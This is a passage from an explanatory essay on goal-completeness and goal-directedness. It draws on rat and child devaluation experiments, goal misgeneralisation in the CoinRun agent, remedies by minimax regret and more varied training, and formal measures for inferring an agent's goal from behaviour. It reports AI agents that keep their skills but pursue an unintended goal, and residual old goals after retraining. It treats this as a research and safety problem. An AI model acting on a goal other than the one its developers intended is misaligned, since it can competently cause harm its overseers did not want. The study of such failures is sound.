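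The objection also overstates the theorems. They apply to an algorithm that can learn how good a candidate is only by testing it, but a goal-complete system receives the goal at the start. When a code is entered, the box can open, sound the alarm or do nothing. A goal can count any combination of these three results as success, which gives 2³ = 8 goals, including an impossible one that accepts none. Each result satisfies four of the eight, so a system that ignores the goal succeeds half the time on average, whether it enters a random code or always opens the box. The model learner can satisfy all seven possible goals on its first try. People would do little better than chance at arranging individual atoms, but their inability to predict or control atoms explains this without a theorem about averages.

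A harder objection to answer is that a system that acts at random until it happens to reach the goal would also be goal-complete, because it would accept any goal it can recognise. Liron agrees that a system this slow is a degenerate case, and relies on the word "effectively" to exclude it. The dispute then depends, as Liron says, on whether Yudkowsky's idea of optimisation power is coherent enough. Goal-completeness therefore adds a range of goals to a measure of effectiveness but can't replace that measure.

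Liron also predicts that AI will converge on goal-complete designs, as electronics converged on general processors. An engineer in the comments expects narrower systems wherever a machine controls something that matters, because engineers prefer the simplest component that does the job reliably. They disagree about what people will build, and settling that wouldn't change what the word "intelligence" should mean.

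### Rats that no longer want the food

Experimenters can take away a rat's existing goal, although they can't explain a new one to it. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes how Adams and Dickinson did this in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Away from the lever, they then made one of the two foods aversive to each rat. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered any food.

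The food must be withheld during the test because, if the lever still delivered it, a rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now had an unpleasant result. Without food, it could adjust only by combining two things it had learned separately: that the lever produces this food and that this food is bad. The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed significantly less than those that had come to dislike the free food.

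In 1982 Adams trained some rats for 100 rewarded presses and others for 500, then again made the food aversive for some of each group. Among the rats trained for 100 presses, those that now disliked the food pressed less than those that still liked it. Among the rats trained for 500, the two pressed equally often. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit.

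The moderately trained rats resemble the model learner, which learns what its actions lead to, and the overtrained rats resemble the policy learner, which learns only what to do in a given situation. While the food was still good, a test of lever-pressing skill would not have told the two groups apart. The analogy with the alarm is imperfect, because dropping an action whose result has become unwanted is easier than pursuing a result one has never wanted before.

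Practice alone doesn't explain why behaviour becomes rigid. In other experiments, rats remained sensitive to the value of the food despite extensive training if they could choose between two actions that produced different foods. Klossek and colleagues tested this on 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies to play clips from two cartoons. The experimenters then showed each child one of the cartoons repeatedly to make it less appealing. Children who had trained with both butterflies on the screen now preferred the butterfly for the other cartoon, but children who had seen only one butterfly at a time showed no such preference. Dickinson had suggested in 1985 that rigidity depends on whether the animal still experiences a connection between how much it does and how much it gets, which it may no longer notice once it performs steadily.

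The effect of training is less regular than the early results suggest. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats were sensitive to the food's value after 16 training sessions but not after two or eight, and that they lost this sensitivity with extended training. In people, a 2009 study found that three days of training produced habits and one day did not, but later attempts to repeat this failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* alone reports five failures to induce habits.

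Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many supposed habits were not habits. Earlier studies devalued a food by letting people eat it until they were full, but a participant might keep pressing to earn some for later. The new experiment, with 107 students, used money instead and changed one outcome from a gain to a loss. Extra training had no effect. The students who kept pressing for the bad outcome tended to be those for whom the devaluation had worked less well, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. We therefore need to know that a system's goal has changed before we call the system inflexible.

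### The coin that moved

Artificial agents raise a related problem, because their developers may be wrong about which goal the agents have learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then put it in random places in new levels. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

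They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's ability carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. An agent that had forgotten how to jump would probably have been less dangerous, since a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" required the same behaviour in every level, so the rewards couldn't indicate which goal was intended. This is the problem of several rules fitting the same examples, applied to goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

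It can even be unclear whether a network has one goal. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent behaved as if its goal was to go right, even though its own estimates favoured staying at the wall.

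More varied training greatly reduced the failures, even when only 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later collect them anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may still not be enough. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese that lies in the same corner in 99% of its training mazes. If the best possible reward per maze is 1, a mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can produce this mouse. It may fail every time if the cheese is always somewhere else.

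Their remedy is to keep training the mouse on the mazes in which it falls furthest short of the best possible result. A mouse that ignores the cheese will then keep getting mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy within a margin ε of the optimum under this method is also within ε of the best possible reward for any mixture of the same mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training but didn't always prevent the failure. The proof assumes that developers can generate mazes in which the two goals differ, and that the reward is correct in those mazes.

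Retraining an agent for a new goal may not fully remove the old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects. By giving every object a single score, they could predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often for about 90% of the pairs they had held back. The retrained agents continued to value features of the first object, even when the second object had none of those features. Retraining the policy learner to sound alarms might similarly leave it with some tendency to open boxes. A system that takes its goal as an input would avoid this problem if it followed the input reliably.

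### Can an observer detect a change of goal?

All these experiments infer goals from behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the inference explicit by comparing two explanations of what a system does. On one, the system is a device that reacts to its situation by fixed rules. On the other, it is an agent that pursues some goal more or less competently. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

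P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The device explanation allows any rule that depends on the last move and the cell in front, while the agent explanation allows four goals, one for each balloon. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability of each path under each explanation, so the explanation with the lower number is better.

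| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another (one goal allowed) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path (changes of goal allowed) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

The last two rows show that the method can recognise a change of goal, but only if the observer has allowed for one. Otherwise a system that changes goals seems to pursue a single goal very badly, and the device explanation comes out as more probable. Even when the observer allows for changes, each one makes the agent explanation less probable, so the method works best when changes are rare. Langosco and colleagues used the same approach to separate the two kinds of failure in a simple grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a system that went to the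 goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for one that got stuck.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead asks how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. For a single decision among n actions, its measure is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ log π_β(action taken) − log(1/n) ],

where π_β(action taken) is the probability that the assumption gives to the action, and β is the degree of competence the observer ascribes to the system. In its example, a mouse can go left or right and cheese lies on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 with natural logarithms, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

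For the boxes, we can give the model learner and the policy learner one try each and ask them, with equal probability, to open the box or to sound the alarm. With base-2 logarithms, the measure gives these scores:

| Goal the observer assumes | Model learner | Policy learner |
|---|---|---|
| Open the box, whatever the request | 4 bits | 10 bits |
| Do what the request says | 10 bits | 4 bits |

The lower scores come from predictions that are right half the time. The best such prediction gives the expected code a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,023 codes. It gains 9 bits when the expected code comes up and loses about 1 bit when it doesn't, so it gains about 4 bits on average.

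So the measure can register goal flexibility if the observer varies the request and includes it in the assumed goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* recommends including the instruction for agents that take one. But an observer who tried every possible goal would find one that gives each system the full 10 bits, which shows that both systems pursue some goal but not which of them could pursue a different one. If every request had been to open the box, the two systems would also have scored the same on both goals, just as nobody could tell a coin-seeking agent from a right-running one until the coin moved.

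Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger. Each goal can fit the same behaviour, and an observer can always describe a goal in more detail. This is a good objection to the idea that behaviour reveals one true goal, but a weaker objection to the comparison in the table, where the request specifies the goal and the only issue is whether the system carries it out.

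They also mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that first tests what an agent can do and then measures how fully it uses those abilities for a given goal. This would distinguish two failures that look the same from outside. The policy learner doesn't sound the alarm because it hasn't learned which code does so, whereas a model learner whose only goal was open boxes would have learned the code but would not enter it.
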